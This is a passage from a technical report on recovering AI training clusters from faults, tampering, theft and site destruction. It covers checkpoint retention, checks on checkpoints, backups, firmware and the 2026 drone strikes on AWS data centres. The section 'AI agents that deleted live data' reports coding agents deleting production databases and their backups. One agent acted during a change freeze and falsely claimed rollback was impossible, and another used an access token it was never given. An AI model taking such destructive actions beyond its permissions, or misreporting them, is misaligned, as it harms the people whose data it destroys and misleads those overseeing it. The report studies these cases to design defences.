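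Newer systems can save checkpoints with almost no interruption to training. ByteDance's machines copy their state into one another's memory during training, interrupting it for no more than 0.04 seconds, so they can save at every step. Like Maersk's domain controllers, these copies protect against a broken server much better than against a saboteur, and newer copies soon replace them. As recovery from ordinary faults comes to rely on such live copies, developers have less everyday reason to maintain the slower copies in storage, which they would need after tampering.

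### Retention and detection delay

Young's formula applies to failures that staff notice immediately and that leave the last checkpoint intact. Tampering may meet neither condition. If an intruder alters the weights of a run on day 40 and staff discover it on day 46, every checkpoint saved since the intrusion contains the alteration or its consequences.

| What the operator keeps | Number of copies | Oldest copy on day 46 | Newest clean copy | Training lost |
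|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly copies for 48 hours | 48 | Day 44 | None | All 46 days |
| Daily copies for 30 days | 30 | Day 16 | Day 39 or 40 | 6 to 7 days |
| Weekly copies for the whole run | 6 | Day 7 | Day 35 | 11 days |

The hourly copies are useless here, and saving every 19 minutes, as the formula recommends, would not help. What matters is that the retention window exceeds the detection delay. To be certain of a clean copy, the operator also has to allow for the gap between copies:

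retention window ≥ detection delay + gap between copies.

The training time lost will be at least the detection delay and at most that delay plus the interval between two checkpoints. Faster detection therefore reduces the loss and allows checkpoints to be kept for a shorter period.

Keeping checkpoints for a long time can take little storage. At the checkpoint size that Lablup measured, 30 daily copies take up 39 TB, which is less than the 62 TB for 48 hourly copies and under 2% of that cluster's storage. For a model with two trillion parameters, the daily copies would need about 760 TB, a real expense but a small one compared with the cost of the run. A sensible schedule is to keep hourly copies for two days, daily copies for a month and weekly copies for the whole run.

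Developers already keep some old checkpoints for other reasons. The *K2-Horizon* team saved one about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, but usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. These could rescue a run if tampering were discovered late. The project's automatic restarts would have helped less against tampering. The monitoring program checked only the training loss, a measure of the model's error, and had no safeguard against resuming repeatedly from the same checkpoint. That is adequate for ordinary instability, but an alteration that left the loss normal would not have triggered an alarm.

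Nobody knows in advance how long detection will take. The intruders who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout had been inside the networks for at least six months, longer than many training runs last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study, advises operators to plan for intruders who go unnoticed for a long time. This uncertainty is the best argument for keeping at least a few checkpoints from across the entire run.

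Someone who can alter a running job may well have an account that can delete its checkpoints, so older copies need immutable storage or separate administrators. Setting the retention period in days is safer than keeping a fixed number of copies, because with a fixed number, any fault or intruder that causes extra saves will push out the clean ones.

If the intruder changed the training data or code, the operator needs earlier versions of those as well as clean weights, since the resumed run would otherwise repeat the damage. ByteDance records every code change and can return to an earlier version automatically. Doing so resolved 9.2% of the failures in its large jobs.

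Going back a week is also expensive. If a cluster costs $100,000 an hour, repeating six and a half days of training costs $15.6 million, so managers will want good evidence that the newer checkpoints are bad before they agree to discard them.

### Faulty chips that look like sabotage

Such evidence is hard to obtain because hardware can cause similar damage by itself. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip calculates a wrong result without any sign of a fault. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips pass today's factory tests.

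*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, which would be about six of the 419. Google's Gemini team estimated that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). In Meta's later run, numerical errors and silent corruption together caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. These figures probably understate the problem, since they leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

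The machines in a training run combine their gradients at every step, so a wrong gradient from one bad chip changes the weights on all of them. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced errors into the calculations of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors caused short spikes in the loss, and others left the weights permanently different. Repeating the latest step as soon as a detector raised an alarm largely prevented the harm. However, the models were much smaller than those in the largest runs, and the method works only if the detector catches the error. *TrainSDC* adds that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not necessarily the most harmful, because some of them fade as training continues while others bias later steps. A detector that looks only for sudden jumps may therefore miss the most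 harmful errors.

Tampering can produce the same symptoms. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers corrupted GPU memory and made models substantially less accurate. Even without an attacker, the cause is often unclear. Wan and colleagues found that invalid numbers can come from bad data, faulty code or defective chips. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to more than ten million. Engineers traced the parameters to a server that diagnostic tools confirmed was faulty, but the jump could have been mistaken for a clumsy edit.

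The most useful clue is whether the error recurs wherever a particular machine is used. ByteDance has a test for this. With 24 machines, for example, engineers divide them into six groups of four and run a shortened version of the job on each group. They then form six new groups, separating machines that were together before, and run it again. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times.

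If the error appears in every group, the code, the data or the checkpoint is a more likely cause than a chip. If it appears in only one, a faulty chip is likely but not certain, because tampered firmware on one machine would produce the same result. The test works only if a single machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is usual for accidents, but a saboteur has no reason to tamper with only one. The error also has to recur during the test, and some errors rarely do. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible, and the chip maker's own diagnostic tool detected only 70% of cases at the company.

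Better knowledge of natural faults may eventually help investigators distinguish them from sabotage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* used three million hours of simulation to catalogue how faults in a GPU change its results. An alteration that fits none of the known patterns would deserve suspicion, although a skilled saboteur could imitate a known pattern. For now, operators should keep the suspect machine and the affected checkpoints until someone has investigated, because the normal routine of sending the machine back for repair and deleting the bad checkpoints destroys the evidence.

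### Checking a checkpoint

Operators can verify checkpoints in several ways, each covering a different part of the path from training data to stored file.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that the file has not changed since the hash was first calculated. In the example above, a hash taken on day 41 would match on day 46 even though the weights would still be bad. The reference hashes also need protection, since an intruder who can replace both the file and its hash leaves no mismatch.

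With a digital signature, the training system signs the checkpoint's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify that the key's holder signed it. This proves the checkpoint's origin but not that the training was clean, because the system will also sign altered weights if an intruder controls the training job. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that protects keys and verifies software at start-up. It makes the key much harder to steal but does not prevent the system from signing altered weights.

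Provenance records cover more of a checkpoint's history by listing the earlier checkpoint it came from, the code, data, settings and machines used, and the people who approved any changes. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next. These records are most valuable after someone discovers tampering, because they help investigators date it and choose a checkpoint from before it. They cannot show a change that bypassed the recording system, and an accurate record can still list a poisoned dataset that everyone believed to be harmless.

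The most direct check is to load one checkpoint, repeat the same training steps on other machines, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A difference means something interfered with the calculation or the file. The check requires every part of the first checkpoint, including the state of the random number generator, and ideally a calculation that always gives identical results. Computers round after most additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Salpekar and colleagues get identical results by switching off several speed optimisations, but they do this on single servers to find faulty hardware. A full run normally keeps those optimisations, so rounding differences could mask a small alteration.

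Repeating everything would double the cost of training, so an operator can only sample. Suppose staff repeat a random 1% of all hours. If an intruder interfered in every one of the 144 hours between day 40 and day 46, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%.

If the intruder changed the weights once and then left, the chance of catching it falls to 1%, because only the hour of the change would give a different result when repeated. Later hours start from bad weights but train on them correctly. Staff also have to sample before they delete the hourly copies, because the shortest stretch they can repeat from daily copies is a whole day. If the data or code was already bad, the repeat will reproduce the damage.

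When the harm shows up in the model's behaviour, staff can test old checkpoints to find out when it began. They test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Five tests are enough for 30 daily checkpoints. This works only if the tests reveal the harm, and a saboteur planting a hidden flaw would try to keep ordinary tests from detecting it.

Hashes and signatures take very little compute and catch changes to stored files, so they suit routine checks. Repeating part of the training is expensive and worth doing mainly for important milestones or when staff already suspect tampering. No combination of these checks can prove that a run was clean from the start. A known-good checkpoint is therefore usually one saved some time before the earliest known sign of tampering, in case there were earlier signs that nobody found.

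### Recovery against theft

A checkpoint could be useful to a thief because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, it is a portable copy of the model as well as the means of recovery. The foundation recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and strictly control access to it.

Storing backup checkpoints in more places raises the risk of theft much more than storing more checkpoints in each place. Keeping 30 daily checkpoints where the latest is already stored adds little risk, because the latest is normally the best version of the model and a thief would gain little from the others. Each additional location adds more risk because it has its own administrators, network connections and doors.

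Suppose each location that stores checkpoints has a 1% chance a year of having a copy stolen and a 5% chance of losing its copies to damage or deletion, independently of the others. With one location, the chance of losing every copy is 5%. A second location reduces that to 0.25% but raises the chance of theft from 1% to about 2%. A third reduces the chance of losing every copy to 0.0125% and raises the chance of theft to about 3%. These numbers are assumptions, but for a wide range of values, the second location provides most of the reduction in the risk of loss, while each further location adds about the same risk of theft. If the two locations shared an administrator, the second would be much less useful for recovery but no safer from theft.

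Encrypting checkpoints lets an operator keep more copies with less risk from theft, since a stolen copy is useless without the key. But recovery then depends on the key, and an operator who loses it loses every copy at once. One solution is to divide the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. The operator can then still recover after losing two parts, and a thief would need to steal three. However, three of those people must be available in an emergency.

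A limit on outgoing data, which Guo and Tomlinson mention as an option for some high-security data centres, cannot prevent theft by itself if it is high enough to permit daily off-site copies of checkpoints. To send one 1,295 GB checkpoint to another site each day, a facility needs to transmit about 15 MB a second. At that speed, the 204 GB of weights that a thief wants would take less than four hours to send. The operator also has to restrict where the data can go, or carry encrypted drives to the second site.

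How many copies of its checkpoints a developer should keep, and for how long, depends on the model. A developer who fears that a foreign state will steal its most capable system has good reason to keep checkpoints in only two well-guarded locations, and to delete most of the intermediate ones once training has finished and staff have checked the result. Theft matters little for an open model such as *K2-Horizon*, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. It can keep copies in as many places as it can afford, and only has to make sure that nobody alters them all.

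## Backups, identity systems and firmware

A clean checkpoint is useful only on machines that the operator can trust. That includes nearly all machines after an ordinary fault, but perhaps none after an intruder has held administrator rights for weeks. Any server may be running altered software, the intruder may know the password to any account, and the tools that normally reinstall servers are on the same network as the intruder. The operator must then rebuild the systems from a source the intruder never reached.

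### The order of a rebuild

Each step of a rebuild relies on the steps before it:

1. Trusted installation media. Staff fetch operating systems, firmware and configuration files from offline storage and check their hashes against a list kept somewhere else. They also need a few computers that have never touched the old network.
2. Keys and administrator accounts. Staff set up a new directory and replace every password and key, except the keys that unlock the backups.
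3. Management network. Staff reinstall the switches, name servers and installation servers that control everything else.
4. Server firmware. Staff restore it on each server before they install an operating system.
5. Storage. Staff bring the storage systems back and load known-good copies of the data.
6. Job scheduler. It needs the accounts, the servers and the storage.
7. Workloads. Training and inference come last.

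In Guo and Tomlinson's scheme, the management zone also configures servers and provisions storage and networks, so staff have to restore it before they can properly set up anything else. Firmware comes before storage because a server with altered firmware could damage the restored data again.

Rebuilding the directory of user accounts is the most tempting recovery step to shorten. Restoring the old directory from a backup brings back thousands of accounts at once, including any that the intruder added. A new directory avoids this, but staff then have to reconnect every program that used the old one. A reasonable compromise is to restore the list of ordinary users, issue them all new passwords, and create the administrator accounts from scratch.

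During the rebuild, the facility in effect has two networks. Each server moves from the old one to the new one once, after cleaning, and nothing else connects them. (When to begin, if the intruder may still be inside, is a separate decision.)

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier", because an intruder who controls it can spread damage across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management plane as a Tier-0 network, the most protected class, reserved for systems that control all the others. A clean management plane is also useful in a rebuild, because it can reinstall thousands of servers remotely.

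### Four kinds of copy

The data that staff load in the fifth step can come from four kinds of copy, which survive different events.

Replication continuously updates a second copy of the data, often within seconds of a change. It protects very well against hardware failure. But it copies every change, including deletions, so a replica in another city can lose a file moments after the original does.

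A snapshot records the state of the data at one moment. It usually sits in the same storage system as the data and stores only what has changed since the previous snapshot, so it takes up little space and is quick to restore. It can undo a recent mistake, but it is normally lost if the storage system is lost, and an administrator can usually delete it.

An immutable backup survives an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, provided that the ban on changes applies to administrators too. Software enforces the ban, so it does not protect the backup from fire.

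An offline copy is a tape or drive that staff have disconnected and put on a shelf, where no remote intruder can reach it. It is the slowest copy to restore and often the oldest, because somebody has to connect it for every update. James L (2019), a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that the more often an organisation backs up, the less it loses.

| Kind of copy | Loss of the main storage system | Mistaken deletion | Stolen administrator account | Fire in the building | Tampering found weeks later |
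|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Survives | Lost | Lost | Survives if elsewhere | Altered too |
| Snapshot | Usually lost | Survives | Usually lost | Lost | Survives if kept long enough |
| Immutable copy | Survives if on another system | Survives | Survives | Survives if elsewhere | Survives if kept long enough |
| Offline copy | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if elsewhere | Survives if kept long enough |

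The offline copy does best in the table, but relying on it alone would make recovery from every small fault slow. Most operators will want a replica or snapshots for everyday faults, plus an immutable or offline copy in another building for rare events. The retention window for the last column follows the same rule as the one for checkpoints.

### The fire in Daejeon

At about 8:20 p.m. on 26 September 2025, a fire started in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre of the South Korean government. Police suspected that it began in six lithium-ion batteries, according to BEST Magazine, a battery industry publication. The fire affected 647 government services, and 73 were back by 4 p.m. on Monday, nearly three days later. The government expected that restoring the core systems would take up to a month. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys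 work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) lists the postal service, the emergency call service and public warning systems among the services that stopped.

TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the fire burnt 384 battery packs and took down 96 systems, 95 of which had backups. The exception was G-Drive, a cloud storage system that held 858 TB of government officials' work files. By 2 October the government had concluded that the data would be difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

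The other 95 systems also took time to restore. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), citing figures submitted by a member of parliament's office, reports that only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a standby server ready to take over, and 19 had equivalent protection for their storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. They had copies to restore from but no failover, so the government had its data but no machines to run it on.

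A developer could easily have a store as large as G-Drive, since a month of daily checkpoints for a model with two trillion parameters takes up about 760 TB. Restoring that much data is slow. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) a second, an assumed speed, 858 TB would take

858,000 ÷ 1.25 = 686,400 seconds,

or about 8 days. To meet the three-day target that the earlier example set for research data, the link would have to carry about 26.5 gigabits a second without interruption. An operator who has a backup but has never done this division may have an RTO that the network cannot meet.

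### Who can delete the copies

A copy in another building would have protected G-Drive's data from the fire, but not from anyone whose account could delete both copies. Intruders look for such accounts, as the ransomware cases showed.

The simplest defence is to give the backup system its own administrators, with accounts in a separate directory, so that the people who run the servers cannot delete the backups. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024) goes further and suggests that no customer account, including the machine accounts used by backup software and security scanners, should be able to destroy a backup. If the customer needs to delete something early, the customer and the backup provider authorise it through a separate channel agreed beforehand. Microsoft says it keeps Azure backups in its own storage account, outside the customer's subscription.

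An intruder can also make backups useless without deleting them, by disabling every account that can open the backup system or by deleting the encryption key. NCSC therefore advises customers to arrange a way in that works when all their own IT is down, such as a passphrase that they store physically and confirm by phone. It also suggests printing the master key on paper and locking it in a safe, which is a sound precaution because the safe does not depend on the directory.

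Two-person approval means one person requests a deletion and another must confirm it. Microsoft offers this for critical operations on its backup service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, requires it for critical operations involving the most sensitive models. The two approvals should come from separate systems, because if both people log in through the same directory, anyone who can reset its passwords can give both approvals.

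Delayed deletion, also called soft delete, keeps a deleted backup recoverable for a set time. The default on Microsoft's service is 14 days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before it ends, as NCSC also emphasises. If the delay is 48 hours and an intruder deletes everything at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data is permanently lost at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 14 hours before staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday. Either the delay has to be longer than the longest period in which nobody checks, including public holidays, or an alert has to reach somebody at home through a system that the intruder doesn't control.

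NCSC wants alerts for both failed and successful attempts, and for less obvious changes such as backups that stop running or a shorter retention period. It reasons that interference with backups can precede an attack on the main systems, so an alert may be the first warning of that attack.

With these controls, nobody can quickly remove a file that should never have been in the backup, and a retention period set too long by mistake fills expensive storage until it expires. A deleted copy of model weights also stays available to a thief for another two weeks. For most data, the protection outweighs these drawbacks, and encryption limits the risk for model weights, as it does for checkpoints.

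The draft AI security guidance by Thiergart and colleagues specifies ten families of controls from NIST's general catalogue but leaves out contingency planning, the family that includes backups. The omission may be deliberate, since this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and expects laboratories to adopt most existing controls anyway. Still, a laboratory that followed only the draft could build a very secure facility with no plan for restoring it.

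### AI agents that deleted live data

Several companies have lost live data in the past two years to AI agents that had valid credentials and no hostile intent.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent's output stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

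The most detailed account comes from a victim, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on 26 February. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment based on a file listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates while he copied the file from the old laptop. The agent loaded that file, so the list of things to remove now described the live platform.

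The agent then deleted everything on the list, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev also blames himself for two decisions. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent say it would delete the infrastructure through Terraform, thought its explanation was logical, and let it continue.

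Two months later, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that, according to the founder, a single command removed the database and the backups attached to it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that those backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

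Early reports described PocketOS's data as lost, but Tom's Hardware later reported that the company had recovered it. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), written for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it found an access token on the user's computer that was valid for the customer's whole account. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours if a person made them in its web dashboard, but immediately carried out those requested by software. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway kept disaster copies at another site and says the customer recovered all its data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

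Another Railway customer had run into the same gap on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent because the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. People can easily mistake a protection that covers only one way of deleting data for full protection, particularly when they use that way themselves and their software uses another.

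In both of the 2026 cases, the customer recovered from a copy that its own credentials could not destroy, though neither customer had planned this. An agent should therefore not have permission to delete recovery copies, shorten their retention or change their keys. It may need to create backups, but it has no everyday need to do any of these things. An agent should also need a reason to read backups, because read access could be used to steal the data.

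The storage system has to enforce this limit, since an agent can misread an instruction. Grigorev added deletion protection in two places after his accident, but he notes that a command can still switch it off, and an agent with his rights could run that command. An agent also has the permissions granted by every credential it can find. The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it, so operators should remove such tokens from machines where agents work, or issue ones that expire quickly and cover a single project.

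Guo and Tomlinson, who class AI agents as potential insiders, recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions. Grigorev's case shows the weakness of relying on approval, since he was watching and saw no problem. People who have accepted an agent's last hundred proposals will probably accept the next one. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that Railway's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. What happened better supports his more modest advice to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

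All of these were accidents at small companies, and they are public mainly because the victims wrote about them. They show that agents can delete live data and the nearest backups within seconds. They provide little evidence about how often this happens, or about agents that manage large clusters, which may have much wider permissions.

### Firmware that outlasts a reinstallation

Reinstalling an operating system replaces what is on a server's disks, but firmware is stored elsewhere, in memory that keeps its contents without power (NIST, *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). The most important case is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which runs independently of the server's operating system, so a reinstallation doesn't change its firmware.

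A BMC can also change a server's start-up settings, install other firmware and control how the server starts. If an intruder has altered the BMC, they may regain control of the server at the next restart, even after staff have reinstalled the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that altered firmware can survive even when the disks are replaced. Staff could therefore return a server that seems clean to the new network with the intruder's software still on it.

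Guo and Tomlinson describe the risks to BMCs in general terms: leaked credentials, insecure remote-access interfaces, exploitable memory errors, and attackers moving from the BMC into the server it manages. Attackers with full access to a server, for example because they rent the whole machine, can also alter its start-up firmware. A company that rents out entire servers therefore has reason to restore their firmware between customers.

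*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), NIST's Special Publication 800-193, sets out three functions a machine needs to withstand such changes.

Protection prevents unauthorised changes to firmware. The machine accepts new firmware only if it has a valid digital signature, and stores firmware where ordinary software cannot write to it. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* applies this protection to both the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the start-up firmware.

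Detection finds firmware changes that protection didn't prevent. A hardware root of trust, the same kind of component that can protect checkpoint signing, checks the firmware before it runs. The check has to start in hardware because altered firmware that checked itself could report that it was unaltered.

Recovery replaces damaged firmware with an authentic copy, which the machine may hold in protected storage or fetch from elsewhere. The firmware's settings need to be restored the same way, since authentic firmware with altered settings can still do harm.

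A machine with only the first two functions can detect that its BMC has been altered and refuse to start. This is safe, but a saboteur who altered 5,000 BMCs would still put 5,000 servers out of service until technicians rewrote each chip with separate equipment or replaced the board. The recovery function is therefore the most valuable to an operator who fears sabotage, although it is probably the easiest to overlook in a purchase because it makes no difference in normal operation.

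None of the functions covers every case. As with checkpoints, a signature proves only where firmware came from, so it doesn't help if the maker was compromised or if authentic firmware contains errors. The recovery copy may also be an old version with flaws that later updates fixed. If so, staff should update the firmware before reconnecting the server.

Many components besides the BMC have firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation lists accelerators, network cards and switches, and observes that buyers have little bargaining power because few companies make these parts. A server with one BMC, one start-up program, eight accelerators, eight network cards and four drives would hold 22 pieces of firmware, and a facility with 5,000 such servers would have 110,000 to check. That is too many to check by hand, so operators need machines that can prove electronically which firmware they are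 running. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hardware security features take years to develop, and advise laboratories to approach accelerator makers while designs can still be changed.

### How long a rebuild takes

With assumed numbers, an operator can estimate how much automation is worth. Suppose that a facility has 5,000 servers and that an installation server can reinstall them in batches of 100, at 20 minutes a batch. The job takes

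5,000 ÷ 100 × 20 = 1,000 minutes,

or about 17 hours. If 20 technicians do it by hand at 15 minutes a server, it takes

5,000 × 15 ÷ 20 = 3,750 minutes,

or about 63 hours. This assumes that 20 technicians are at work day and night, which requires about 60 people in three shifts. A team of only 20 people who work eight hours a day would need almost eight days.

Automated reinstallation takes 17 hours only if the management network and the BMCs are clean, because it runs through them. Suppose the intruder altered the BMCs and the servers can't restore their own firmware, so a technician has to spend 15 minutes at each one. The technicians finish 100 servers every 75 minutes, while the installation server needs only 20 minutes for each batch. The whole job takes about 63 hours again, and automation saves almost no time. If the servers can restore their own firmware in 10 minutes, each batch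 takes 30 minutes and the job takes 25 hours.

The other steps, whose times are also assumptions, add to both figures. The storage step would take far longer if staff had to restore hundreds of terabytes.

| Step | Firmware restores itself | Technicians restore firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Installation media and clean computers | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Keys and administrator accounts | 6 hours | 6 hours |
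| Management network | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Firmware and operating systems | 25 hours | 63 hours |
| Storage | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Job scheduler | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Workloads | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 51 hours | 89 hours |

If cluster time is worth $100,000 an hour, the 38-hour difference is worth $3.8 million per rebuild. Both rebuild times far exceed the eight-hour RTO for training in the earlier example. That target was realistic for a power cut or a failed directory, but an operator should set a separate one for a full rebuild.

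Some services can return before the rest. If the firmware restores itself, staff can rebuild a first group of 300 servers in three batches, which takes an hour and a half. With the other times unchanged, inference could restart on those servers after 27.5 hours. Work on installation media, accounts and the management network takes 18 of those hours. An operator can shorten that work only in advance, by keeping the media current, the clean computers in a cupboard and the keys in a safe that more than one person can open.

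## Losing a whole site

Spare servers and a clean backup are little help if the building that holds them is on fire or the authorities have closed it. The work has to move elsewhere or wait for repairs. The best publicly documented deliberate attack to cause such a loss happened in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf.

### The strikes on the UAE and Bahrain

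AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres and designed to fail independently of the others. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that a region's zones are physically separate but within 100 km of each other.

On 1 March 2026, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. According to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a timestamped copy of AWS's public messages, firefighters then shut off the mains supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

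AWS steered work to the region's other two zones and reported that customers who ran their applications in several zones were unaffected, although extra demand made new servers slower to obtain. About 17 hours after its first message, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone. Customers then could not start new servers anywhere in the region. S3, a storage service designed to survive the loss of one zone, had worked normally until then but began to fail often. The console customers use to manage their systems also broke down when they needed it to move those systems out of the region.

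AWS reported the first trouble in Bahrain within three minutes of the second UAE failure. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the strikes simultaneous. AWS's messages do not give the time of each impact, but they show that UAE customers had most of a day to leave while their region still worked.

Drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly and damaged one in Bahrain by striking nearby. The strikes damaged the structures and power supply, and in some cases water used against the fires did further harm. AWS at first described the failures as localised power issues and confirmed the strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military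 attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS's public estimates for the UAE became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Never, for data held only in the first zone; no date for the rest |

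Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* describes the April statement as the first official dashboard update since the initial outages. In it, AWS urged customers to move everything they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. AWS had also suspended billing. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted that week.

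Bahrain lost only one zone at first, and until 3 March AWS suggested the region's other zones as an alternative to leaving. Then a second zone failed and the whole region went down. AWS dates this to April, but Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a network company's incident log, mentions trouble in a second Bahrain zone on 24 March. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company that uses AWS, states on 1 April that databases in Bahrain could not be moved, backed up or restored. Customers therefore had about three weeks to leave.

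Most did, according to AWS. For the others, AWS announced in September that data held only in Bahrain is permanently lost, because the damage spread over several zones and exceeded what the redundant design could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). A customer who had copied data to every zone in Bahrain but nowhere else could have lost every copy.

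The third UAE zone operated normally in March, but the September message also lists it as affected, without explaining what happened to it. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports Iran's claim in July that it had attacked the hub with cruise missiles, but AWS's account of Bahrain mentions only the damage in March and April. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies AWS's status feed, still showed a major outage in both regions on 18 November, 262 days after the first strike. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

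AWS began recovery before the buildings were repaired. It changed the S3 software to work with the remaining equipment, and within two days customers could store new files and read them back. Many older files stayed unavailable because they were on equipment that still needed repair. AWS also prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data out, which was probably the most useful thing it could do while the region was still under threat. MongoDB let its customers extend the expiry dates of their snapshots. Other operators should do the same, since automatic deletion may continue during an outage that prevents new backups.

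These were general cloud sites. The affected services included SageMaker, which AWS customers use to build AI models, but AWS did not mention damage to accelerators in its messages.

### Customers whose data had to stay

Some customers could not follow AWS's advice because data-residency laws require them to keep their data within the country. Christian names government agencies, financial institutions and healthcare providers among those affected. He concludes that they had no legal way to restore their services abroad and had to wait for the outage to end.

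That is too strong for banks in the UAE. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 10 March that the central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data to foreign data centres. No other Gulf country had relaxed its rules in a similar way. Several large UAE banks had outages after the strikes. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said at the time that it was unclear whether these were connected to AWS, but a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, cites a person familiar with the situation who said the AWS outages had affected some banking.

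Nine days is quick for a regulator, but it is a long time for a payment system to wait. Permission also comes too late if the only copy is in a building without power. An organisation under such a law should therefore ask its regulator in advance which events would allow it to move, for how long, and whether it may already keep an encrypted copy abroad. If the regulator refuses a copy abroad, the organisation can keep a second copy inside the country, with another provider or on its own premises. That protects against a fire, but much less against a war that reaches the whole country. Governments can also arrange legal protection for data held abroad, as Estonia does by keeping copies of important state data in a Luxembourg data centre with protections similar to an embassy's.

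### How much capacity to keep free

Moving work requires free machines at the destination. Suppose that *n* equal zones each run at a share *u* of their capacity. After *k* of them fail, the others can carry the whole load only if

*u* ≤ (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*.

A service running in three zones can lose one without dropping work only if each zone runs at no more than two thirds of capacity. To lose two, each must run at no more than one third. Three zones at 80% carry 2.4 zones' worth of work. If one fails, the operator has to drop 0.4 ÷ 2.4, or 17%, of the work, and if two fail, 58%.

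| Equal zones | Highest load that survives losing one | Highest load that survives losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

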